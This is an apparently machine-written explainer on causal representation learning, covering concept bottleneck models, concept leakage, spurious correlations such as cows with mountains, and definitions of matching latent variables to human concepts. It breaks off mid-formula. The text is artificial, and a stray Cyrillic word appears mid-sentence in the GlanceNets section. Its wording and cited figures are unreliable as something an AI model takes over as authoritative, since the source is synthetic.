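# Matching a neural network's latent variables to human concepts with causal representation learning

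## Why a network's internal variables need matching to human concepts

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover the variables that produced raw data, such as images. A neural network built to do this turns each image into a short list of numbers, ideally one for each variable. The numbers have no names, so anyone who wants to interpret them, or check a decision based on them, has to work out which number represents, say, colour and which represents size, and on what scale. Matching the learned variables to human concepts means working this out, preferably from only a few human-labelled examples.

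Naming a network's internal variables matters because explanations in terms of raw input leave open which concepts the network responded to. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a classifier that tags a picture of a red sports car as "positive". A map of the pixels behind the decision would highlight the car, but would not show whether the classifier responded to a car, to redness or to sportiness. An explanation in terms of concepts could show this, but only if the internal variable named "red" tracks redness.

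### A block on a table

A camera might be fixed above a table, photographing a painted block that someone moves between shots. The block's position, its colour and the amount of light on it change from one photograph to the next. A network takes in a photograph as many thousands of pixel values and returns a list of three numbers, such as 0.8, −1.3 and 2.1. This list is the photograph's latent representation. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a review for statisticians, define a representation as a hidden numerical summary of data that encodes meaningful features. The part of the network that computes the list is the encoder, and the entries of the list are the learned variables, M.

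A concept, C, is a property of the picture that a person can name and judge. Which concepts are useful depends on the person. Marconato and colleagues observe that a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial" in an explanation that a patient would not understand. A causal variable, G, is a quantity that helped produce the picture and that someone could in principle change. Concepts and causal variables are often closely related but not identical. For example, the light on the block is a physical intensity, while a person's judgement of it might be a rating from one to five.

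Causal variables can affect one another. If a lamp stands at the left end of the table, a block further to the right receives less light. A structural causal model records such facts with one equation per variable, giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and a random noise term N:

$$G_{\text{light}} := r(G_{\text{position}}, N_{\text{light}})$$

The equations for position and colour contain only noise terms. An intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts its dependence on its usual causes. For example, using a dimmer to hold the light on the block constant replaces the equation above for the light with a fixed value. This doesn't move the block, but sliding the block along the table does change the light on it.

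Correlations alone do not reveal whether changing one variable would change another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe even though changing the stork population would not affect births. Similarly, if a photographer tends to put red blocks on the left, colour and position correlate, but repainting a block does not move it. Under the definitions of Marconato and colleagues, variables can correlate because they share a common cause, yet each can still be changed separately.

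The mixing function f turns the causal variables into the observation, X = f(G). Here it consists of the optics of the scene and the camera. The function is unknown, and it mixes the variables so that a single pixel at the edge of the block depends on position, colour and light. Schölkopf and colleagues therefore call images "entangled views" of a causal system. The encoder has to undo the mixing.

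Without further assumptions, data alone cannot show that an encoder has succeeded. This is the problem of identifiability. Suppose that position and colour vary independently and that each follows a standard bell curve. One network stores position and colour as its first two numbers. A second network stores their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and its decoder (the part that turns the numbers back into an image) reverses the arithmetic. The scaled sum and difference also vary independently and follow standard bell curves. Both networks therefore generate the same distribution of photographs, and more photographs cannot help us choose between them, although only the first has a variable for colour. Moran and Aragam make this argument for factor analysis, the classical linear method for finding hidden variables, and explain that deep generative models have the same problem. They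 give two solutions, which are to restrict the form of the model or to collect richer data from different environments, meaning datasets drawn under different conditions.

A model is identifiable when all versions that fit the data have the same variables, up to a stated set of changes. Usually, these changes are reordering the variables and transforming each one separately. So even a fully successful model of the block photographs might have colour as its first variable, light on a reversed scale as its second, and position in unfamiliar units as its third.

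### Concept bottleneck models

A more direct way to get named variables is to train the network to output them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave this older idea its current form. The first part of the network maps an image to a list of concepts that people chose beforehand, and the second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For the block, the first part would output position, colour and light, and the second might predict whether a robot arm can grasp it. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts: separately, both using the true concepts; one after the other, with the second part trained on the first part's output; or jointly, with a weight that sets how much accuracy on the concepts counts relative to accuracy on the answer.

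Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The jointly trained model's accuracy was close to that of an ordinary network. Its typical error on the arthritis grade, which runs from 0 to 3, was 0.42, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary network, and it misclassified 19.9% of the bird pictures, compared with 17.5%. The design also lets a user correct the model. When they replaced two predicted concepts per X-ray with their true values, the error on the grade fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They call this replacement an intervention too, although it changes a value inside the network, not the patient's knee.

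This approach requires a concept label for every training image, which *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still lists among the drawbacks. The larger problem is that a model trained on these labels does not always learn the concept.

### The cow and the mountain

Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, imagine a training set of photographs from Switzerland, where the cows stand in front of mountains. In the extreme case, every picture with a cow contains a mountain and every picture without a cow lacks one. The labels for "cow" and "mountain" are then identical, so a detector of jagged skylines gets a perfect score on "cow", and training does not favour a detector of the animal over it. More labelled photographs of the same kind do not help. Nor does a test set of them, because the error shows only in pictures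 that break the correlation, such as one of a cow on a beach. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a skewed validation set can hide a model's reliance on such a correlation.

*Invariant Risk Minimization*, a 2019 paper on learning from several environments, uses the example of cows on green pasture and camels in the desert. Its working definition of a spurious correlation is one that we do not expect to hold in the future as it did in the past. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five families of current vision models on everyday objects, including cows, shown with things they do or do not usually appear with. Scores were 5 to 11 percentage points lower for the unusual combinations. The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it.

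Concept predictors behave in the same way as those general recognition models. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs and measured how much the concept predictions changed on a scale from 0 to 1. Covering the body part that a concept refers to changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one picture, the network still predicted the tail's colour with the tail hidden, because a bird's head and body indicate what its tail looks like. Raman and colleagues also found that predictors became steadier when the training set contained more of the possible combinations of concepts, as one would expect if correlation is a large part of the problem.

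*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) measured how correlations between concepts affect probes, which are small classifiers trained with labels to read a concept off a network's internal activity. The probes' scores held steady when the correlation between two concepts in the training data was at or below 0.5, and got worse above that. This suggests that mild correlations are tolerable, but the cow and the mountain are a problem because they rarely appear separately.

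Bottleneck designs do protect against one kind of spurious correlation. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network had an error rate of 62.7%, and the joint bottleneck model 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as a black wing, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds and the model could not rely on any one of them to predict it. This protection fails when the background is correlated with the concept itself, as when mountains accompany the concept "cow". Koh and colleagues also warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

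A related fault is concept leakage, in which a learned concept carries information that does not belong to its meaning. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found it by shrinking the bottleneck for the knee X-rays to a single concept. A predictor given the true value of that concept made errors between 0.59 and 0.80 on the arthritis grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained network made errors between 0.44 and 0.50, though it should have had no more information. Its learned concept evidently contained much more about the knee than it was meant to. Training the two parts of the network separately removed this advantage, but it would not help with the cow example, where the labels themselves are ambiguous.

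*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes leakage to the training objective, which requires each internal component to predict its concept but doesn't require it to exclude other information. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. Forcing the components to be uncorrelated doesn't solve the problem, because each one can still encode several concepts (*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, 2021).

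*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage need not be a defect. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, it argues, and a model that must recognise reptiles without a concept for scales has to carry the missing information somewhere. The paper shows that a model can do this and still respond properly to corrections. This is a fair defence of leaky models as predictors, but it is less help to someone who wants to know what a particular number in the network stands for.

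### Recovering first, naming second

Fokkema and colleagues instead use two steps. First, a causal representation learning method takes a large set of unlabelled images and separates the variables that generated them, giving M. Then a person labels a small number of images with the concepts C, and a statistical procedure estimates the alignment map α, which takes M to C. The map specifies which learned variable corresponds to which concept and how to convert the variable into the concept.

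For the block photographs, the encoder first produces three unnamed numbers for every picture. Someone then records the position, colour and brightness for perhaps twenty pictures. This second step needs few labels because there are only six ways to pair the numbers with the names, and each pair then needs only a simple curve, such as a straight line that converts the second number into a brightness rating. A bottleneck model would have to learn the entire mapping from pixels to brightness from its labelled pictures.

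The division also limits the effect of spurious correlations. If the first step has put the cow and the mountain into separate variables, the second step only chooses between them and cannot build a "cow" detector out of skyline pixels. A labelled sample in which the two always appear together would still leave the choice undecided, and Fokkema and colleagues have to assume a limit on how strongly the learned variables correlate. But a few labelled images of cows without mountains help a lot, because they only have to settle which of the two variables represents the cow.

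Much of the difficulty is in the first step, which has to overcome the identifiability problem. Existing methods make assumptions about the causal variables or the mixing function, or use special kinds of data, such as video or images from before and after an intervention. The approach also assumes that the concept corresponds to something that generated the image, which is true of colour but much less clearly true of "cosy" or "suspicious".

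### Where the idea came from

The first step grew out of research on disentanglement, the search for representations in which each learned variable depends on at most one of the variables behind the data. Most of that research assumed that the variables behind the data vary independently. Schölkopf and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this is the special case of a causal model in which no variable causes any other, an assumption that excludes the lamp on the table. They also mention forks and knives, which tend to appear together in pictures even though a representation should treat them as separate things.

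Their paper set out the programme that the field has followed since. They observed that research on causality mostly starts from variables that someone has already defined, whereas a camera produces pixels. They called discovering high-level causal variables from such low-level data a central problem for AI, and acknowledged that there was no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations. Moran and Aragam present their review as an account of recent progress on this problem.

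The second step comes from concept-based models, which existed before they had that name. Koh and colleagues trace them to 2009 work on recognising faces and animals by their attributes. Marconato and colleagues combined the two lines of research. Their 2022 model aligned a disentangled representation with concept labels but assumed that the concepts were independent. Their 2023 framework allows some dependence but requires interventions that people have to annotate. Fokkema and colleagues dropped the interventions from the matching step and asked how many labels a correct match requires.

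## What counts as a match between a variable and a concept

Finding the learned variable that matches "colour" requires a definition of a match. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proposed one based on communication, which they describe as a game of name transfer. If a person names a learned variable "colour", an explanation that mentions the variable should mean what the person takes it to mean.

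### The name-transfer game

The player has one knob for each property of the block photographs (position, colour and light) and a display of the three learned variables. Turning a knob is an intervention. Suppose first that the lamp now lights the table evenly, so that moving the block no longer changes the light on it and each knob changes only one property. If turning the colour knob changes only one of the three variables, the player names that variable "colour".

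The definition relies on changing a concept directly because labels alone can mislead. If most red blocks are on the left, a variable for position also varies with the colour labels, even though repainting a block doesn't change it. Datasets rarely allow such direct changes, so in practice people rely on labelled pictures.

In symbols, each learned variable that is meant to be interpretable must have the form

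$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j)$$

Here π(j) is the index of the causal variable that the learned variable M_j encodes, N_j is independent noise, and μ_j is the function that converts the causal variable into M_j. Marconato and colleagues set two conditions, which we can call no mixing and monotonicity.

No mixing means that the variable for colour stays the same as long as the block's colour does, even if the block's position or the light changes. Every property the person has a name for must also have at least one learned variable. Monotonicity means that as the paint goes from pale to dark, the average value of the variable always rises or always falls. The average is over the noise, so a single photograph of a darker block may get a lower number than one of a paler block. Marconato and colleagues explain that this allows for an inexact encoder.

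The function μ maps the scene to the network, and the alignment map α maps M to C. If the concept is itself a causal variable, α therefore has to undo μ. Fokkema and colleagues use a stricter definition of a match, in which an invertible function connects each concept to exactly one learned variable. Marconato and colleagues allow several learned variables to encode the same property, since a person can trace every copy back to that property.

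If a representation meets both conditions, a person can name its variables by changing each one once, so ten concepts take ten changes. Marconato and colleagues compare this with a representation that preserves all the information about ten yes-or-no concepts but mixes them together. Matching could then take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labelled examples, one for every combination of concept values.

They don't think a match has to be perfect. People communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently, and a match may only need to hold for the values that come up. For example, a model that sorts ripe apples from unripe ones needs its color variable to be reliable for red, but not for blue. Even a perfect match does not guarantee understanding, since a person can misread an explanation through inattention or information overload.

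### Why disentanglement is not enough

The no-mixing condition is essentially disentanglement under another name. To test whether a learned variable M_j is disentangled, we can set the block's colour from outside, let position and light vary as they normally do, and record the distribution of M_j. Then we set position and light to particular values as well and record the distribution again. The score is the distance d between the two distributions, for the worst choice of position and light, averaged over colours:

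$$\mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}}\, d\big(p(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i)),\; p(M_j \mid do(G_i = g_i,\, G_{-i} = g_{-i}))\big)\Big]$$

The symbol "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside, and G₋ᵢ stands for all causal variables except Gᵢ. A representation is disentangled if, for every learned variable, this score is zero for at least one causal variable.

Marconato and colleagues prove the equivalence in both directions. If M_j depends on colour alone, setting position and light changes nothing, and the score is zero. Now suppose that M_j depends on both colour and light. With only the colour set, the distribution of M_j is an average over all levels of light. With the light set too, it is the distribution at one level. These can agree at every level only if the light makes no difference, which contradicts the assumption. (One detail falls outside the equivalence. A network whose variables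 all encoded colour would be disentangled, but position and light would have no variable.)

Disentanglement places no limit on the shape of μ. Suppose that the paint comes in ten shades of red, numbered from pale to dark, and that the learned variable takes these values:

| Shade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value | 7 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

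This variable responds only to colour and loses no information, because every shade has its own value. But a player who turns the knob steadily from pale to dark sees the number jump up and down. Knowing the values for shades 4 and 6 does not help the player guess the value for shade 5, so the player has to label all ten shades to learn the scale. If the variable were monotone, the value for shade 5 would have to lie between the other two. Disentanglement also permits a worse case, in which a variable gives several shades the same value, so nobody can use it to tell those shades apart.

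The methods that Fokkema and colleagues build on recover each continuous variable up to a smooth, invertible function. A continuous, invertible function of one number must either always rise or always fall, so a successful recovery is automatically monotone. The monotonicity condition matters more for properties with separate values, like the ten shades, and for encoders without such a guarantee.

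### Concepts that take several numbers

Some concepts do not fit into one number. A network might store shape (square, ellipse or heart) as a one-hot code of three numbers, with (1, 0, 0) for a square and (0, 1, 0) for an ellipse. The code is easy to read, but no single number corresponds to shape.

Position can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the causal variables are the block's distances across and along the table, but the network uses polar coordinates, a distance from one corner and an angle. A block at (3, 4) has distance 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. Sliding it sideways to (0, 4) changes only one causal variable, but the distance becomes 4 and the angle becomes 90 degrees. Each of the network's numbers mixes the two causal variables, even though together the numbers describe only position.

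Marconato and colleagues define a block-wise match. They divide the causal variables and the learned variables into groups, and each group of learned variables may depend on only one group of causal variables. Variables may mix within a group, and the person names whole groups instead of individual variables. Instead of monotonicity, they require the function for each group to be invertible on average and "simulatable", meaning that a person can anticipate how the learned variables will respond to a change.

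Simulatability has no formula. Marconato and colleagues accept rotating and shifting a pair of coordinates and then rescaling each one, but say that other invertible functions could distort the coordinates so much that nobody could follow them. They also say that the concepts in a group must belong together. Nose shape and sky colour would be hard to name as a group, because changing the nose might alter the numbers for the sky. They call this a psychological matter and suggest testing it with user studies, so the block-wise definition is only partly mathematical.

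### Concepts that cause one another

If one concept causes another, changing the first also changes the second. Marconato and colleagues use the example of a piece of metal that changes colour as it heats up. Suppose a network has three learned variables: the temperature in Celsius, the colour, and the temperature in Fahrenheit. Changing the metal's temperature changes all three. Someone who expected only one variable to change might conclude that the colour variable contains information about temperature that it should not.

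We can find out by holding the colour fixed, for instance by painting the metal, and turning the temperature knob again. Now only the Celsius and Fahrenheit numbers change. Turning the colour knob instead changes only the colour number. Marconato and colleagues prove the general result that, under a block-wise match, setting a group of causal variables from outside prevents interventions on all the other causal variables from changing the corresponding learned variables. Similarly, sliding the block away from the lamp should change the learned variable for light, unless someone holds the light constant.

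The player in this game changes the scene but not the network. The theory of causal abstraction addresses the separate question of whether changing the network's temperature variable should also change its colour variable.

### GlanceNets

The 2023 definition developed from the one in *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), which used the same two conditions but without noise and введ a concept-based model designed to satisfy them. A GlanceNet contains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the picture from the list. During training, a penalty keeps the numbers close to a simple distribution, which encourages disentanglement. Concept labels for some of the pictures tie particular numbers to particular concepts, and the other numbers serve only to rebuild the picture. The final prediction is a weighted sum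 of the concept numbers alone.

The experiments compared GlanceNets with concept bottleneck models on three datasets: dSprites (simple white shapes on a black background), MPI3D (objects held by a robot arm), and photographs of celebrities. The share of training pictures with concept labels ranged from 1% to 100%. The researchers scored the match by fitting a linear regression between the learned variables and the true ones and checking how far its weights were spread over several variables. GlanceNets scored higher in 13 of 15 comparisons, with similar accuracy on the final prediction. On the two artificial datasets, labeling 1% of the pictures was enough for a high score, but on the celebrity photographs neither model did well with so few labels.

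A linear score measures how well a straight line fits the relation between a variable and a concept, so it can miss a good match that is monotone but curved. The labels also described the variables that generated the pictures, which may not be the concepts that the reader of the explanation uses. Marconato and colleagues listed this as one of the design's drawbacks in 2023.

### Concept leakage as excess accuracy

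Defining a match also lets us define concept leakage precisely. A learned variable leaks if it helps predict something that its concept has no bearing on.

Marconato and colleagues tested for this with dSprites in 2022. They trained encoders on pictures of a white figure that varied in shape, size and rotation but was always near the centre. Every picture was labelled with those three properties. They then moved the figure around and trained a classifier to tell, from the learned variables alone, whether the figure was within a certain distance of the point (0, 0). The answer depends only on position, so variables that encoded only shape, size and rotation would have been useless.

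The bottleneck model's leakage was 80%, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect accuracy. The autoencoder inside the GlanceNet did worse, at 98%. The encoders were trained only on figures at the centre, so training had not determined how their variables should respond to figures elsewhere.

The complete GlanceNet had almost no measured leakage because it has an extra step that rejects unfamiliar pictures. This step rejects a picture if the picture's numbers are far from those of every training class or if the network rebuilds it poorly. Each rejected picture received a random label, which by construction lowers the measured leakage. The low score therefore shows that the network recognised unfamiliar pictures, but not that its variables were free of information about position.

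A similar test with handwritten digits showed the same pattern. The encoders learned concepts for the digits 4 and 5, and a classifier then had to tell whether other digits were odd or even. Leakage was about 28% for the bottleneck model (an accuracy of 64%). It was about 30% for the GlanceNet without the rejection step and 2% with it.

In 2022 Marconato and colleagues treated leakage as a failure on unfamiliar inputs. Their 2023 definition is more general. Let Y be the label that depends only on position. For an encoder that gives each picture one fixed list of numbers, leakage is

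$$\Lambda = \max_q \mathbb{E}[\log q(Y \mid M)] - \max_r \mathbb{E}[\log r(Y)]$$

The first term is the score of the best predictor that can use the learned variables, and the second is the score of the best predictor without access to them. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that a predictor assigns to the right answer. If half of the pictures are positive, the best predictor without the variables always assigns a probability of 50%, which scores −1 with logarithms to base 2. A predictor that always assigns a probability of 100% to the right answer scores 0, so leakage is at most one bit.

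Both scores use data in which someone has set the position from outside. Without this step, the definition would penalise good variables. If large figures tended to appear on the left, even a perfect variable for size would help to predict position. Setting the position at random removes this correlation, so any remaining accuracy must come from information about position inside M. Later scores, such as those in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025), instead subtract the information that the true concept provides.

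Marconato and colleagues prove two bounds on leakage:

$$I(M; Y) \le \Lambda \le I(G_{\text{pos}}; Y)$$

I(A; B) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B and is zero if the two are independent. The upper bound means the variables cannot contain more information about the label than the position does. The lower bound means any information about the label in M counts as leakage. Both bounds also hold for encoders with random outputs. If the encoder is deterministic, the lower bound is an equality.

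A representation that meets the no-mixing condition therefore has no leakage. Its variables depend only on shape, size, rotation and noise. Once someone sets the position from outside, none of these is related to position, so the best predictor of a label that depends on position alone can do no better than guess at the base rate. The 98% result was possible because the proof covers only pictures for which the condition holds. The condition may have held for figures near the centre, but it failed for figures elsewhere.

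Marconato and colleagues also argue in the other direction, that zero leakage shows that M contains no information about position. This does not follow. They rely on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which states that processing data cannot add information to it. Since the label is computed from the position, M cannot tell us more about the label than about the position:

$$I(M; Y) \le I(M; G_{\text{pos}})$$

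Both the preprint and the journal version state this inequality backwards. To see why this matters, suppose that the variable for size also records whether the figure is on the left or the right, and that the label is whether the figure is in the top or the bottom half. The variable doesn't help predict this label, so the leakage is zero, even though the variable contains one bit of information about position. A leakage test therefore detects only information that helps predict the label it uses. A safer test would try to predict the position itself from the variable.

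Leakage can also occur with familiar pictures. Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail", which are true of both. It may still succeed if, for example, its "fur" score is 0.8 for dogs and 0.9 for cats. Some researchers attribute this to storing a yes-or-no concept as a continuous number, which leaves room for extra information. Marconato and colleagues attribute it to mixing, since a continuous variable that responded only to fur would not separate cats from dogs. The two explanations are compatible, because a continuous scale lets the variable carry the extra information that mixing adds.

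### What a standard bottleneck leaves out

Almudévar and colleagues found that the training objective of bottleneck models in effect lacks a no-mixing condition. In their terms, a variable is sufficient if it contains all the information about its concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. Standard training makes variables sufficient but not minimal, and high accuracy on the concepts is evidence only of sufficiency. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model whose variable for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps the model predict "male".

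Almudévar and colleagues add the missing requirement to the training objective. In their minimal concept bottleneck model, a second small network predicts each learned variable from the true value of its concept, and training penalises the error. Anything in the variable that the concept does not explain increases the error, so training pushes the encoder to discard it. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 for yes and −3 for no. For a continuous concept, the target is three times the concept's value, so a variable that reaches its target is also monotone.

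To measure leakage, they left some known properties of the pictures out of the list of concepts. They then estimated how much the learned variables reduced uncertainty about these properties, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares the standard model with the strictest version of the minimal model. Besides MPI3D, the datasets are Shapes3D (simple coloured scenes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), CUB (the bird photographs) and AwA2 (photographs of animals).

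| Dataset | Leaked information, standard | Leaked information, minimal | Task accuracy, standard | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows support Almudévar and colleagues' argument most clearly. The task was to name an object's shape, which the listed concepts predicted poorly. The standard model still named the shape almost perfectly, and it predicted every concept with 100% accuracy, so checking concept accuracy alone would have revealed no problem. The model also kept information the task didn't need, such as about a fifth of the information on orientation in Shapes3D. The results on real photographs are weaker. On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed hardly any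 of the leaked information, and they acknowledge that complete removal remains difficult for varied data.

They see the lost accuracy as a sign that the model has stopped using information it should not have. Espinosa Zarlenga sees it as a reason to accept some leakage, as long as a known part of the representation carries each concept and the rest carries what the list of concepts lacks. One model in that paper had 22 variables for bird concepts and 500 unnamed ones. It identified 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model without leakage, and the two models predicted the concepts almost equally well. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that extra information about the task can be useful if the model keeps it under control, but that information about one concept in the variable for another is always harmful.

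The definition of a match is compatible with part of Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal, because the definition applies only to the variables that are meant to have names, and a network may have others. If each of the 22 concept variables responds to one concept, they match, whatever the other 500 variables contain. An explanation based on the 22 would then be correct but incomplete. If the concept variables themselves contain the extra information, they do not match, even if the model responds well to corrections.

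Minimality does not rule out a variable that detects only mountains when cows and mountains always appear together. Such a variable is both sufficient and minimal for the label "cow". The minimality penalty removes information that the label does not predict, but here the label perfectly predicts the mountain.

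## When human concepts can be treated as causal variables

A match connects a learned variable to one of the causal variables that generated the data. This helps someone who thinks in concepts only if each concept is a causal variable or follows closely from one. This assumption is easy to accept for the colour of a painted block, but harder to accept for the mood of a film review.

The claim that a concept is a causal variable can also mean two things. It can be about the world that produced the data, where repainting the block changes the photograph, or about the network's computation, where changing the internal number for colour changes the network's answer. Either can be true without the other. In the Swiss photographs, a skyline detector inside the network may control the answer "cow", although putting a mountain behind a field does not produce a cow. Conversely, a network that predicts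 whether a robot arm can grasp the block may store the block's colour accurately and never use it.

Treating a human concept as a causal variable in the world depends on four conditions. The concept should depend on only one causal variable, or one group of them. Someone should be able to change it in a well-defined way. The person's vocabulary should include everything that links its concepts. The concept's value should be visible in the picture.

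### One concept, one causal variable

Marconato and colleagues treat the person as a second observer, who looks at the same picture as the network and turns it into concepts. A concept in this sense is a judgement that comes after the picture, so it cannot have caused it. It can stand in for a causal variable only if it depends on that variable alone:

$$C = h(G_i)$$

Here G_i is one causal variable or one group.

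Colour blindness is their example of a mild failure. Some people cannot tell certain wavelengths of light apart, even though those wavelengths help to produce the picture. If someone gives red and green blocks the same name, the concept still depends on colour alone, but h is not invertible. We can still match a network to this person by merging the two colours, but we cannot do the reverse, because we cannot tell from this person's labels which of the two colours a block has. The stricter definition of a match requires an invertible function, so it excludes this concept even though the learned variable is usable.

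Their other example is a ripe apple. Its appearance is caused by biological processes that most people know nothing about. People instead use the concept of redness, which Marconato and colleagues describe as a feature that evolution and culture have made useful. They say that redness is not causally related to the apple's appearance. This seems too strong, since painting a green apple red changes how it looks. But the example does show that whether a concept can be treated as a causal variable depends on the level of description. If the causal variables are the pigments in the skin, redness is a function of one group of them. If they are the processes in the tree, redness may depend on many of them at once, in which case a network that recovered them perfectly would have no single variable for redness.

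Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, avoid this problem by assuming only that each concept has a simple geometric form in some representation, not that the hidden variables are the true mechanism behind the data. They learn the concepts from filtered datasets, such as one with only pictures of dark red objects. The method can learn concepts that have no causal variable of their own. But filtering only selects among existing pictures, so it cannot show what would happen if someone changed the concept.

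### Changing a concept from outside

Some concepts are easy to measure but have no definite way of changing. A standard example, which Spirtes and Scheines discussed in 2004, is total cholesterol. It is the sum of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, give a simplified version with numbers. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and a heart disease score follows the equation

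$$\text{HD} = 2\,\text{LDL} - \text{HDL} + N$$

In data from this model, people with one more unit of total cholesterol have a score that is half a unit higher on average. But the effect of raising total cholesterol by one unit depends on how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL. Each unit of LDL adds two units to the score and each unit of HDL subtracts one, so if a share w of the increase is LDL, the effect is 3w − 1. This equals the half-unit difference in the data only when LDL and HDL rise equally.

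Reversing the arrow, so that heart disease causes total cholesterol, does not help. The reversed model predicts that raising the score by one unit raises total cholesterol by a sixth of a unit. But if someone raises the score that much by adding half a unit of LDL, total cholesterol rises by half a unit. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that, if both of these actions count as interventions, no causal model of total cholesterol and heart disease predicts their effects correctly.

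Concepts in pictures can have the same problem. For example, a cup and a sheet of paper each add one object to the clutter on a table, but the cup is much more likely to get in a robot arm's way.

The cholesterol example depends on which actions count as interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues use a conversation to show why this is hard to decide. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not affect A. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and asks him to try again. When Omar finds an action that leaves A alone, she takes this as confirmation. But no result could have counted against her claim, because she accepted an action as the right intervention only if its result matched her prediction. Someone who believed that B causes A could defend that view in the same way.

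Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four requirements that each sound reasonable:

- If an action has the same results as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- One action does not count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes.
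- An action that creates new dependencies between the variables does not count as an intervention.

Anyone who accepts all four is in Sofia's position, so at least one must be rejected. One option is to count any action that gives B its new value, even if it also changes other things. Omar's first attempt would then have refuted Sofia. This option is strict, because a single clumsy action can refute a sensible model.

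Another option is to count only the simplest action that makes the change. This fits common sense about experiments, since a study that pays people to smoke for a week no longer measures the effect of smoking if they also take up exercise to compensate. But "simplest" has to be defined, and the definition can change the effect. Jørgensen and colleagues describe someone who can go to six places, three on the left and three on the right. Two of the three on the left bring a reward. If going left means choosing one of the three at random, it brings a reward two times out of three, as past data predict. If it means taking the shortest walk to the left, it never does, because the nearest place has no reward.

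In causal representation learning, recovering the variables does not determine which actions count as interventions on them. Suppose an encoder has recovered position and colour from photographs of a block, where someone changed only one of the two at a time. If a new assistant repaints the block whenever they move it, predictions that assume moving the block leaves its colour unchanged will be wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues show that the training environments alone cannot rule this out. We also need an assumption about all the actions people might take.

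They also argue that there is no unique set of true causal variables, because different sets can all give correct predictions. A human concept can therefore be treated as a causal variable even if it doesn't appear in a physicist's description of the scene, as long as predictions about the effects of changing it are correct.

### Concepts missing from the vocabulary

A list of concepts can mislead even if each concept on it is sound. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine a traveller who believes that the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting further from the other. But if the traveller dives into the ocean, both distances shrink, and the traveller cannot make sense of this without a concept of depth.

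Parisini and colleagues call a missing concept like depth "frustrating". Take two known concepts, r and l, and a feature j that the network has learned without labels. The three are frustrated if

$$\text{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \text{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

where Z_rl measures how similar the two known concepts are, and S_rj and S_lj measure how similar each is to the feature. The two distances move in opposite directions, so Z_rl is negative. Depth is negatively related to both distances, so the product on the right is positive, and the signs conflict. A missing concept that has nothing to do with either distance, such as the colour of the traveller's coat, creates no such conflict.

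The similarities give more weight to directions in the network's activity that a small classifier trained on the task responds to strongly. The classifier has to be non-linear, because a linear classifier responds to only one direction, and along one direction the three signs always agree.

In simulations with 600 datasets, Parisini and colleagues found that a frustrating concept made a concept bottleneck model less accurate, both on the task and on the known concepts. An ordinary network was about as accurate when the hidden concept conflicted with the known ones as when it reinforced them, so the task itself had not become harder. They also derived the best accuracy that a predictor can achieve from the known concepts alone in a linear model. It rises with the sum

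$$T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3$$
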